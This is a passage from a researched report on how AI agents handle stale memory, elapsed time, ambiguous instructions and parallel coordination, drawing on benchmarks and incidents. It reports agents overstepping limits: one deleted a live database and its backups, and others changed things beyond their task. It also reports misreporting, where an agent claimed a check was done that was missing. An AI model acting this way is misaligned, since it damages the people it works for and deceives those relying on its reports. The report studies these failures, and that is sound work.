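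A note that has been removed can also become true again. Suppose a user breaks a leg and the assistant permanently replaces "cycles to work" with "cannot cycle". Once the leg heals, the new note will be out of date too, and the user may never mention that they are cycling again. Marking the commute as unknown would at least give the assistant a reason to ask.

Not every contradiction is between an old fact and a new one. *MemConflict*, another test from May 2026, treats updates separately from statements that simply can't both be true and from preferences that depend on the situation. For example, a customer might want parcels left with a neighbour on weekdays and brought to the door at weekends. If the system keeps only the latest note, it will lose one of these instructions. *MemConflict* also scores the answer and the search results separately, so that a correct guess doesn't hide a failed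 search.

Some researchers want deterministic code, which always produces the same result from the same input, to make these decisions instead of the language model. For the numbered statements, the model would only pick out the relevant ones, and a short program would choose the one with the highest number. This removes the step that Qwen2.5-7B so often got wrong, but the model still has to find the right statements. It is also hard to tell how much the code itself contributes, because an earlier comparison of such a design changed the prompt, the format and the model's randomness setting at the same time, as Poikarayil and colleagues point out.

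The approach depends on something like a version number, and it doesn't work if the newest entry is wrong. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a program that resolves contradictions in memory that several agents write to. It doesn't use a language model, and it can leave a dispute open. Compared with keeping the latest entry, it reduced wrong overwrites by 67.8% on one test and 45.3% on another. It was also right more often when it did decide, though the improvement was statistically significant on only one of three tests, which used artificial data. The program also decided fewer cases, leaving the rest for a person or another system to handle.

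### Knowing when to check again

A model gets no signal that time has passed unless the surrounding program provides one. If a customer asks about an order on Monday and returns on Thursday, Thursday's message follows Monday's in the context, as though it had come a few seconds later.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether models check information again when people would want them to. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations based on 76 scenarios. In 29 of the scenarios, such as looking up published specifications, the information hardly changes. In 25 it changes from time to time, and in 22, including stock trading, it can change within seconds or minutes. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again.

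The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long pause before the final question. At least five people judged each version, choosing between a new tool call and a direct answer. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly preferred one option. The judges preferred a new tool call in 1,112 of these cases and a direct answer in 1,904.

With such uneven numbers, simple accuracy would be misleading. An agent that never checked anything would agree with people 63% of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore used what they call the normalised alignment rate (NAR):

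NAR = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Among cases where people wanted a tool call, TP counts those where the model made one and FN those where it did not. Among cases where people wanted a direct answer, TN counts those where the model gave one and FP those where it called the tool instead. The NAR averages the model's success rates on the two kinds of case. An agent that never calls the tool scores ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%, and so does an agent that always calls it.

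None of the 18 models did much better than that. Without timestamps, the best score was just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of a conversation then look identical to the model. With a timestamp on every message, the best model still scored below 65%. Most models called tools more often in both kinds of case when they had timestamps, so they became more cautious but not much better at identifying when caution was worthwhile.

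A model that relies too much on old results may quote yesterday's share price as the current one, while a model that relies on them too little may look up the radius of the Earth again. Needless lookups waste time and money, and they can make other information staler. If an agent spends three seconds confirming a fact that never changes, the order status it read earlier is three seconds older when it acts.

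A simple rule shows what the model would need to know. Suppose that a lookup costs c and that acting on outdated information costs L. If the lookup reliably reveals any change, it is worth making when:

P × L > c

For the $80 refund and a lookup that costs one cent, checking again is worthwhile once P exceeds 0.0125%. With one relevant change every ten minutes, P passes that level in less than a tenth of a second, so the refund agent should always check again. For the radius of the Earth, λ is practically zero, and no pause is long enough to justify another lookup. A timestamp gives the model τ, the elapsed time, but the model still has to estimate λ and L from what it knows about the world.

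The models seem to have had trouble using even the timestamps they were given. Cheng and colleagues read the reasoning that several Qwen3 models wrote before answering and found that it mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4% of cases. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they may judge elapsed time by the number of messages. A general reminder to be aware of the time had little or no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few other models. Further training on part of the dataset produced large gains in the small open models that the researchers tried.

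These results measure agreement with human judges, not whether the information had changed. They also leave out cases where the judges were unsure, which are presumably harder. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could well do better, since training helped so much.

In August, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) found more evidence in *ChronoState* that models can learn to use the time. They fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal calculations of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, rather than writing it in the prompt. The model then had to choose an action based on, for example, whether a saved result had expired. After training, it chose correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 55% for a version that wasn't given the elapsed time. Training with ordinary timestamps in the prompt did better, at 99%.

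However, the prompts in these tasks described the relevant limits, so the model had less to judge than in TicToc. When the researchers tested it on usage quotas, a kind of task they had left out of training, its accuracy fell to 51%. When it was given wrong times, it relied on them and so scored 33%, well below the version that had no times. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks. A program can reliably reject a result that is more than ten minutes old if someone has decided that ten minutes is the right limit.

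### Amazon and the outdated wiki

In early March 2026, shoppers could not buy anything on Amazon's website or app for almost six hours. According to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, the official cause was a faulty software update. The Financial Times then reported that internal documents linked AI-assisted changes to a series of problems.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, presents the Financial Times's reporting alongside Amazon's response. The Financial Times counted four severe incidents in one week. It had also seen two versions of a document prepared for an internal meeting. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but the reference was removed before the meeting.

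Amazon rejected much of this in a public statement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its claims.

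The two sides also disagree about what happened next. The Financial Times reported that experienced staff would have to approve AI-assisted code changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. CNBC, also working from internal documents, reported that senior executive Dave Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon's denial and CNBC's report may be compatible, since extra checks on critical systems need not be a rule about AI.

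Amazon did not say which incident involved the wiki. The headline of Roytburg's article connects the advice to the website's six-hour outage, but Amazon's statement doesn't establish that connection.

Even by Amazon's account, outdated text passed through an AI tool and a person before it caused trouble. An engineer who opens a wiki page can see when it was last edited and may notice that it mentions systems the company no longer uses. An AI tool's answer is newly written and may show neither sign. It is unclear whether the tool repeated the page accurately or also misread it. Amazon later updated its internal guidance, which should help with that advice but not with other outdated pages. Limiting how far a mistake can spread would help whatever its source.

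### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian harm, estimates that the attack killed at least 157 people, most of them children, though other counts differ somewhat. By June, the United States had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby military base but had not officially admitted responsibility.

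US officials have described outdated intelligence as one of several causes of the attack on an Iranian primary school. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports from September, gives the most detail. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

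The correction therefore existed for about seven years without reaching the main database. This resembles the memory systems that stored a new fact beside an old one, but here the two facts were in separate systems, so a search of the main database could not have found the newer one, however well it ranked the results.

Officials also blamed excessive reliance on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses AI to help the military analyse intelligence and direct operations. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

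In earlier reporting, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings may have been in a different system from Maven, or some staff may have seen them while others assumed there were none. If CNN's sources are right, missing information about the data's age does not fully explain the failure.

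The role of AI also remains in dispute. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were looking into whether AI models or other software were to blame, and that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. GZERO Media used the strike as an example of people blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek in late November, described former officials' view that AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. With Maven's help, the US and Israel had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that would have left staff little time to recheck each one.

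The official findings might settle some of these questions. In July, the Associated Press (2026) noted that the US government had not released them or directly accepted blame. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November.

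## Why two systems read the same instruction differently

The shop's two agents disagreed over whether an order from 20 May was "recent", although both had the correct date.

### One instruction, several readings

We can model an instruction as having a set of admissible readings, which are the interpretations that fit both its wording and the agent's context. The agent acts on one of them. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't determine which actions the user intended. By this definition, whether an instruction is underspecified depends on the agent's context as well as the wording. "Refund recent orders" is underspecified for an agent that has only those three words, but clear for an agent that also has a policy defining "recent" as the last 30 days.

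How an agent reads an instruction depends on its context, the role its developer gave it, and what its model learned in training. Models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same agent may read the instruction differently on the next run. The output often doesn't show that the instruction had more than one possible reading, which causes particular trouble when several agents work in parallel.

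The next agent can't easily recover the intended meaning from the words. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that a model's internal state holds far more detail than the sentence it produces. Many different states can therefore lead to the same sentence, and the receiver can't tell which one did. They conclude that human language is a poor medium for coordinating agents, but offer no measurements of their own. Their argument may also be too strong, since people compress their thoughts into words too and still manage to work together. The lost detail matters only if it would change what the receiver does next. For example, "the parcel is ready" could mean that it is packed or that the carrier already has it, and a refund agent would need to know which.

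In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what someone meant by an instruction and how an agent interprets it while running. They explain that the gap arises partly because an agent doesn't automatically know an organisation's standards of conduct. An agent may need to be told that some shortcuts are off limits, which an employee might take for granted.

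The gap is between an agent and whoever wrote the instruction, whereas divergent readings occur between agents. If the writer had one reading in mind and two agents choose different ones, at least one agent has a gap. But both agents can also choose the same wrong reading, in which case comparing their outputs would not reveal the gap.

### The odds of agreement

Suppose that an agent picks reading i with probability p_i, and that n agents choose independently with the same probabilities. The chance that all of them pick reading i is p_i multiplied by itself n times, or p_i^n. Adding up the chances for all the readings gives the probability that the agents agree:

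P(agree) = Σ p_i^n

If an instruction has one reading with a probability of 80% and another with 20%, two agents agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. Four agents all agree only about 41% of the time. The table shows how quickly agreement falls as the number of agents grows:

| Probabilities of the readings | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
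| 80% and 20% | 68% | 41% | 11% |
| 60%, 30% and 10% | 46% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.2% |

Even when 95% of agents would read an instruction the same way, a group of ten will disagree about it about 40% of the time. Agents that agree may also share the unusual reading. If two agents each have an 80% chance of choosing the usual reading and a 20% chance of choosing the unusual one, they will agree 68% of the time, which includes the 4% of the time when both choose the unusual one.

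Agents with different roles may choose readings with different probabilities. If a second agent picks reading i with probability q_i, the two agree with probability Σ p_i q_i. Suppose the support agent takes "recent" to mean 30 days 80% of the time, and the refund agent takes it to mean the billing period 80% of the time. They agree in only 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). Each agent is as consistent as before, so a developer who tested them separately would see no change.

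These percentages are illustrative. A company could estimate its own by giving an agent the same instruction many times and counting how often it acts on each reading.

### Vague scope and specialist words

Many instructions don't specify which objects they cover or how far the agent should go. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe an agent that tells another to "set the counter". The second agent may set the wrong counter, or set the right one to the wrong value.

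Mistakes about scope can cause serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The user meant the agent to stay there, but the instruction did not enforce that limit. The agent deleted the company's live database and backups, which disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on them.

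Permission can also be vague. xAI once told its Grok chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. According to Reid and colleagues, Grok appeared to treat this as an order to be politically incorrect.

Specialist vocabulary causes a different problem, because each agent may be quite sure of its reading. In the hypothetical power cut, the grid agent used "stable" in its engineering sense, while the agent that wrote announcements used it to mean "fixed", as public relations staff would. If each agent picks its own profession's reading almost every time, they will almost never agree, and asking either one how confident it is would not expose the problem.

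### Units, identifiers and the Mars Climate Orbiter

Numbers can also be read in more than one way. If an agent sends "80" to mean $80, but the payment tool expects an amount in cents, the customer receives 80 cents. The same order number can refer to one purchase in the shop's records and a different one in a supplier's.

In September 1999, NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, which was meant to become the first weather satellite around another planet, because of this kind of mismatch. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California handled navigation. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how a file passed between the two teams caused the loss.

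The orbiter used flywheels to control which way it pointed, and periodically fired its thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in the flywheels. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing, which is its force multiplied by its duration, and wrote the result to a file. The navigators used this file to work out the orbiter's path.

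The file gave the impulse in pound-force seconds, but the navigators read it as newton-seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigation team had expected. The orbiter's solar array was lopsided, so pressure from sunlight built up momentum faster than on an earlier, symmetrical spacecraft. Over the nine-month journey, the errors added up. The navigators' estimates of how close the orbiter would first come to Mars kept falling:

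| Estimate | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Target of the course correction on 15 September | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the orbiter fired its main engine | As low as 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with corrected units | 57 km |

NASA considered 80 km the lowest altitude the orbiter could survive. NASA lost the signal on 23 September, minutes after the engine started, and never regained it.

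The file's documentation clearly specified metric units, and the navigators assumed that the file followed it. One sign of trouble was that navigation estimates based only on Doppler data, which measure the spacecraft's speed from shifts in its radio signal, consistently put its path closer to Mars than other estimates did. Staff had noticed discrepancies since the spring but reported them only informally, and nobody resolved them.

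JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* reports that one team used English units while the other used metric. The NASA investigators also listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication between parts of the project, an understaffed navigation team and inadequate checks of the ground software. They noted that mistakes happen on space projects, but that a project's normal processes usually catch them in time.

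The case shows that a written definition gives little protection if nobody checks that the data follow it. An agent that receives a number without a unit from another agent is in the same position as the navigators. However, the case involved no AI agents, and it doesn't show how often they confuse units.

### Shared definitions that drift apart

Reid and colleagues report that semantic divergence, in which organisations use the same terms to mean different things, also affects status flags and units. They note that security specialists at OWASP regard it as a weakness that a hostile agent could exploit.

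Two systems that define a term the same way today may define it differently next month. Suppose a shop and its courier both use "delivered" to mean that the driver has scanned the parcel at the customer's door. The courier then starts counting parcels left at a pickup point as well, while the shop's agent keeps the old definition. The field looks the same, so the agent tells some customers that their parcels are at the door when they are at a pickup point. Both sides need to know which version of the definition the other is using, which is one argument for shared vocabularies.

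### The same words in a different context

An agent may also lack the message that would make an instruction clear. Suppose the shop's manager tells the support agent that the pricing mistake began on 3 June, then asks it to refund recent orders. The support agent has good reason to read "recent" as "since 3 June". If the handoff passes on only the last message, the refund agent can't work this out. It may still choose a sensible reading, but that reading would match the support agent's only by chance.

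The order of messages can matter too. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that two agents planning together may settle on a different strategy depending on which one proposes first, even if everything else is the same. The first proposal becomes part of the other agent's context and can change how that agent reads the task.

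### When instructions clash

Two instructions can be clear and still conflict. Suppose a shop tells its agents to settle every complaint within an hour and to get a manager's approval for refunds above $50. A customer is owed $80, and the manager is away for the afternoon. An agent that puts speed first pays the refund, while an agent that puts approval first waits. The agents need to know which rule takes priority, and a better definition of "refund" or "approval" wouldn't settle that.

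Hu and colleagues describe similar conflicts between performance and safety, though as illustrations rather than experimental results. In another of their examples, self-driving vehicles receive an alert to "slow down due to road conditions", which agents may carry out differently. The alert doesn't specify how much to slow down, so an agent that gives more weight to arriving on time than to caution could reasonably slow down less than one with the opposite priorities. A vague instruction can therefore bring out a difference in priorities.

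### Different models make different choices

Agents with the same instructions and context can still respond differently if they run on different models. Al-Masri (2026), in *Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication Through API Retrieval and Ranking*, gave the same 15 requests to five models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each request was for a ranked list of ten online services that software could use for a particular purpose, such as finding events or forecasting the weather.

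The study compared the contents of two lists, A and B, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of services on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average was 0.36. For two lists of ten, this corresponds to about five shared services.

Al-Masri compared the order of the lists using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share of (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of items in the same order. The average tau of 0.45 means that two models agreed on the order of about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. Claude and DeepSeek agreed most closely, with a tau of 0.65, while the tau for ChatGPT and Mistral was only 0.15. However, the study found no statistically significant differences between pairs of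 models, so these gaps may be due to chance.

Agreement was highest for well-defined services such as speech-to-text and weather forecasting, and lowest for sentiment analysis and AI-generated faces. Al-Masri attributes this to open-ended tasks leaving more room for interpretation. The difference may also arise because some markets have a few famous services while others have dozens of similar ones.

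Al-Masri also concludes that the models disagreed especially strongly about which services to put first, but the comparison behind that conclusion doesn't support it. A measure that gives extra weight to the top of the list averaged 0.33, compared with 0.50 for a similar measure that gives the top less weight. According to the formula in the paper, though, the first measure can't exceed about 0.65 for lists of ten, even if they are identical. Dividing 0.33 by that maximum gives about 0.51, almost the same as the other score.

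The paper refers to 750 ranked lists, but 15 requests to five models produce 75 lists with 750 entries in total. If each model answered each request only once, the results can't separate differences between models from the variation a single model would show if asked again. Recommending different services is also not quite the same as reading the request differently, since two programmers could understand it the same way and still prefer different weather services.

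### Copies of one model

Using the same model for every agent removes one source of divergence. The copies learned from the same data and tend to lean towards the same readings, so they should agree more often than the independence formula predicts. A simple extension shows the effect. Suppose that with probability c, all the agents follow a shared tendency and choose the same reading, and that otherwise they choose independently:

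P(agree) = c + (1 − c) Σ p_i^n

With 80/20 odds and c = 0.5, four agents agree about 71% of the time, compared with 41% if they are independent. If the less likely reading is the wrong one, the chance that all four choose it rises from 0.16% to about 10%. A unanimous group with the shared tendency is wrong once in seven cases, compared with about once in 257 for independent agents.

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank system with five fraud-checking agents that all derive from the same model. When criminals find a wording that this model consistently misjudges, all five agents miss the fraud. The system then reports high confidence because every agent agrees.

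Using different models helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Many models have similar designs and training methods, and share some of their training data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others, which covered more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guesses among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The study used questions with right answers, so it is indirect evidence about how models read ambiguous instructions.

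Copies of the same model can also read an instruction differently, because of randomness or because they have different roles and contexts. The two agents in the power-cut example could run on the same model and still disagree about "stable" if one had an engineer's instructions and the other had a press officer's.

### Guessing, asking and overstepping

In 2026, two groups of researchers measured what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. Both compared each agent's actions with a single intended task, so their results show how often agents miss the author's meaning, not how often two agents disagree.

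In July, Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in total. The versions varied how clearly the instruction stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action and the test environment stayed the same, and the agents could act without asking for approval.

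When the instruction named the target precisely, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted had the intended result and no unwanted effects. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, the figure was 8.6%, and agents changed something they should have left alone in 75.1% of these runs. Vagueness about the intended action lowered the success rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when the potential for damage was higher, in 64.0% of runs on shared or live systems compared with 65.5% on contained, low-impact ones.

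Some agents were much more likely than others to ask a question. The table gives percentages of all runs, and "overstepped" means the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

| Coding program and model | Asked a question | Acted correctly | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
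| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |

Ji and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped without asking anything.

Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex program as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an easier way to ask, but they didn't test this. In a chained workflow, one agent might ask what "the old one" means while another has already deleted something. The study did not include the most capable models of 2026. It also accepted only one action as correct even when the wording fitted several, so some of the failures may have been reasonable guesses.

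*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a larger test with newer models. It combined two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek-v4 and one of GLM-5.3 with each of four agent programs. Each combination attempted 48 tasks with full instructions and with six altered versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, one altered version asked for a suitable summary of a file instead of a count of its lines. Each combination attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

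Unclear or missing goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. That drop includes runs in which an agent sensibly stopped to ask a question, because nobody answered. Unclear or missing constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to all the constraints fell by 73 points. In a chained workflow, broken constraints are probably more dangerous than incomplete tasks, because the next agent receives finished work with no sign that anything is wrong.

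The 73-point drop partly reflects strict scoring. Huang and colleagues removed constraints from the instructions but still scored agents against them, so an agent could fail for breaking a rule it never received. In other cases, the rule was included but ambiguous. One scheduling task prohibited using clearly secret material but described the tools for reading people's profiles as resources for the job.

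When the context was unclear or missing, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens without succeeding more often, possibly because they were searching through likely sources. The same change of program raised one model's success rate and lowered another's. A company that replaces either the program or the model may therefore change how its agents handle old instructions.

Huang and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone answered every question the agents asked. They assumed that an agent with an answer would do as well as one with full instructions from the start. On that assumption, asking clarifying questions would let agents finish some of the work they had left unfinished, but they would still break most of the constraints they had broken before.

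## Agents working in parallel on conflicting assumptions

When an instruction leaves something open, an agent working alone makes a choice and builds on it, so the parts of its work usually fit together. Agents working in parallel make these choices separately and may not discover a mismatch until someone combines the results.

Yan (2025), who works at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives a hypothetical example in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. A lead agent is building a clone of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It asks one subagent to build the moving background and another to build the bird. If each sees only its own subtask, one may produce scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. and the other a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the full task and the lead agent's earlier work can prevent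 this. However, the background and the bird may still clash in visual style, because no instruction specified one and neither subagent could see what the other was drawing.

Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions", meaning choices that the instructions left open and that an agent makes while acting, without announcing them. A lead agent can pass on only information that already exists, so it can't pass on a choice that a subagent hasn't made yet.

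### Two agents in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) measured how well pairs of agents handle this problem in programming. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library and each adds a different feature. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and they are compatible, since for every group of features the researchers wrote one solution that includes them all and passes all the tests. But the features touch overlapping code, and in 77.3% of tasks the separate reference solutions conflict.

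Each agent works on its own copy of the code and sees only the description of its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's context at its next step. When both have finished, the software combines their edits in the same way as Git, the standard tool for merging code, which reports a conflict if both agents changed the same block of lines. If that happens, the software tries keeping both sets of lines, then uses a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences. Finally, it runs the tests for both features on the combined code, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass.

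For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the success rate of GPT-5 and Claude as about 25% in pairs, roughly half that of a single agent. Their counts show a slightly smaller drop, with 42% fewer successes in pairs for GPT-5 and 45% fewer for Claude. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

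In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds a feature, some decline is unavoidable because more features have to work, but this decline was steeper than independent failures would produce. If each agent had an independent 83% chance of success, which fits the result for two, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%.

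### Messages that prevented conflicts but not failures

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. When Khatua and colleagues used only an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. After the software resolved the remaining conflicts, both rates were 27.9%. Claude's final success rate was 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without, a difference that may be due to chance. The messages seem to have mainly prevented conflicts that the software could have resolved.

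Khatua and colleagues distinguish between agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to write. Pairs of agents that shared a plan in their first message had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers. Such detail helps agents avoid overlapping edits, but it doesn't make their code compatible.

One failed run involved Jinja, a library that fills in templates for documents such as web pages. Its "groupby" function sorts items into groups, for example users by city. One agent had to add a "case_sensitive" option, which should be off by default so that "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The other had to add an option to reverse the group order. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words and agreed who would edit which lines. The second agent added both options to avoid a merge conflict,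 but reported that case sensitivity was on by default. The first agent had noted that it should be off, but neither agent checked the other's version.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner could not check.
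- In 26%, communication broke down, for example when an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

In one of the broken promises, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 of a file. It later reported the work as finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and could not see the agent's copy of the code. The percentages are rough because there were only 50 runs, and the true order of the three causes could be different.

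### Results with later models

At least one newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows a similar gap. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that on a subset of 47 CooperBench tasks, a single agent solved 26 and a pair solved only 13. They also judged 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks to be broken, so all scores on the full benchmark need some caution. On the other 469 tasks, the best previously released result was 59.1% for a pair of equals and 74.4% for a team with a lead agent.

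*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a harder test, with 155 tasks of two types. In complementary tasks, the agents' code has to fit together, which fails if, for example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In contradictory tasks, both agents have to change the same code in ways that clash, although a solution that satisfies both requests exists. For instance, one developer wants a sorting function to ignore capitalization, and another wants it to support descending order.

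The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks. They ran three open models on all 155, each in two agent programs. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final code met both requests, with the results for the open models averaged.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
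| One agent does both tasks | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| One agent works after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| In parallel, told that a partner exists | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| In parallel, with messages and the partner's request | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

A lack of coding ability can't explain the drop. When the researchers let agents use the tests to correct their work, a single Opus 4.8 agent solved 98% of the contradictory tasks, while parallel agents with their own tests solved only 38%.

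### Poor teamwork or missing rules?

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents lack social intelligence, including the ability to keep track of a partner's work and to honour commitments. They suggest that training may be partly responsible, because models learn to be wary of claims they can't verify. This hypothesis is hard to reconcile with Chao and colleagues' finding that models usually went along with outdated premises.

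In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these failures come instead from missing concurrency control. Concurrency control is the set of rules that databases use to keep simultaneous work from interfering. In their example, one agent reads a file and starts writing code that uses a function called f_A, while another agent renames the function func_A. Both do their own jobs correctly, but the finished program calls a function that no longer exists. The first agent acted on stale information, as the shop's refund agent did.

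A strict database ensures that jobs run at the same time produce the same result as if they had run one at a time in some order. It can lock a record until one job is finished, or let all the jobs proceed, check for conflicts at the end and rerun any that fail the check. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that neither method suits agents well, because models take so long to reason.

If missing rules are the main problem, having agents take turns should help even when they are no better at teamwork. But if poor teamwork is the main problem, agents should fail even when they have nothing to overwrite.

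CooperBench can't settle the matter because its agents couldn't start again after a failed merge. They had separate copies of the code, and the software checked for conflicts at the end, much as a database might. Yang and colleagues cite results from a coding system called CAID, in which agents scored 63.3% with separate copies and checks at merging, and 55.5% when they shared one copy. A single agent scored 57.2%. These results suggest that isolation helps, but they don't show how much of CooperBench's gap better rules would close.

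The November results give stronger support for rules. Letting one Opus 4.8 agent finish before the other started raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54%, using almost the same number of tokens, even though the model was no better at teamwork. However, taking turns also gives the second agent information, since it can read its partner's finished code instead of guessing what the partner will do.

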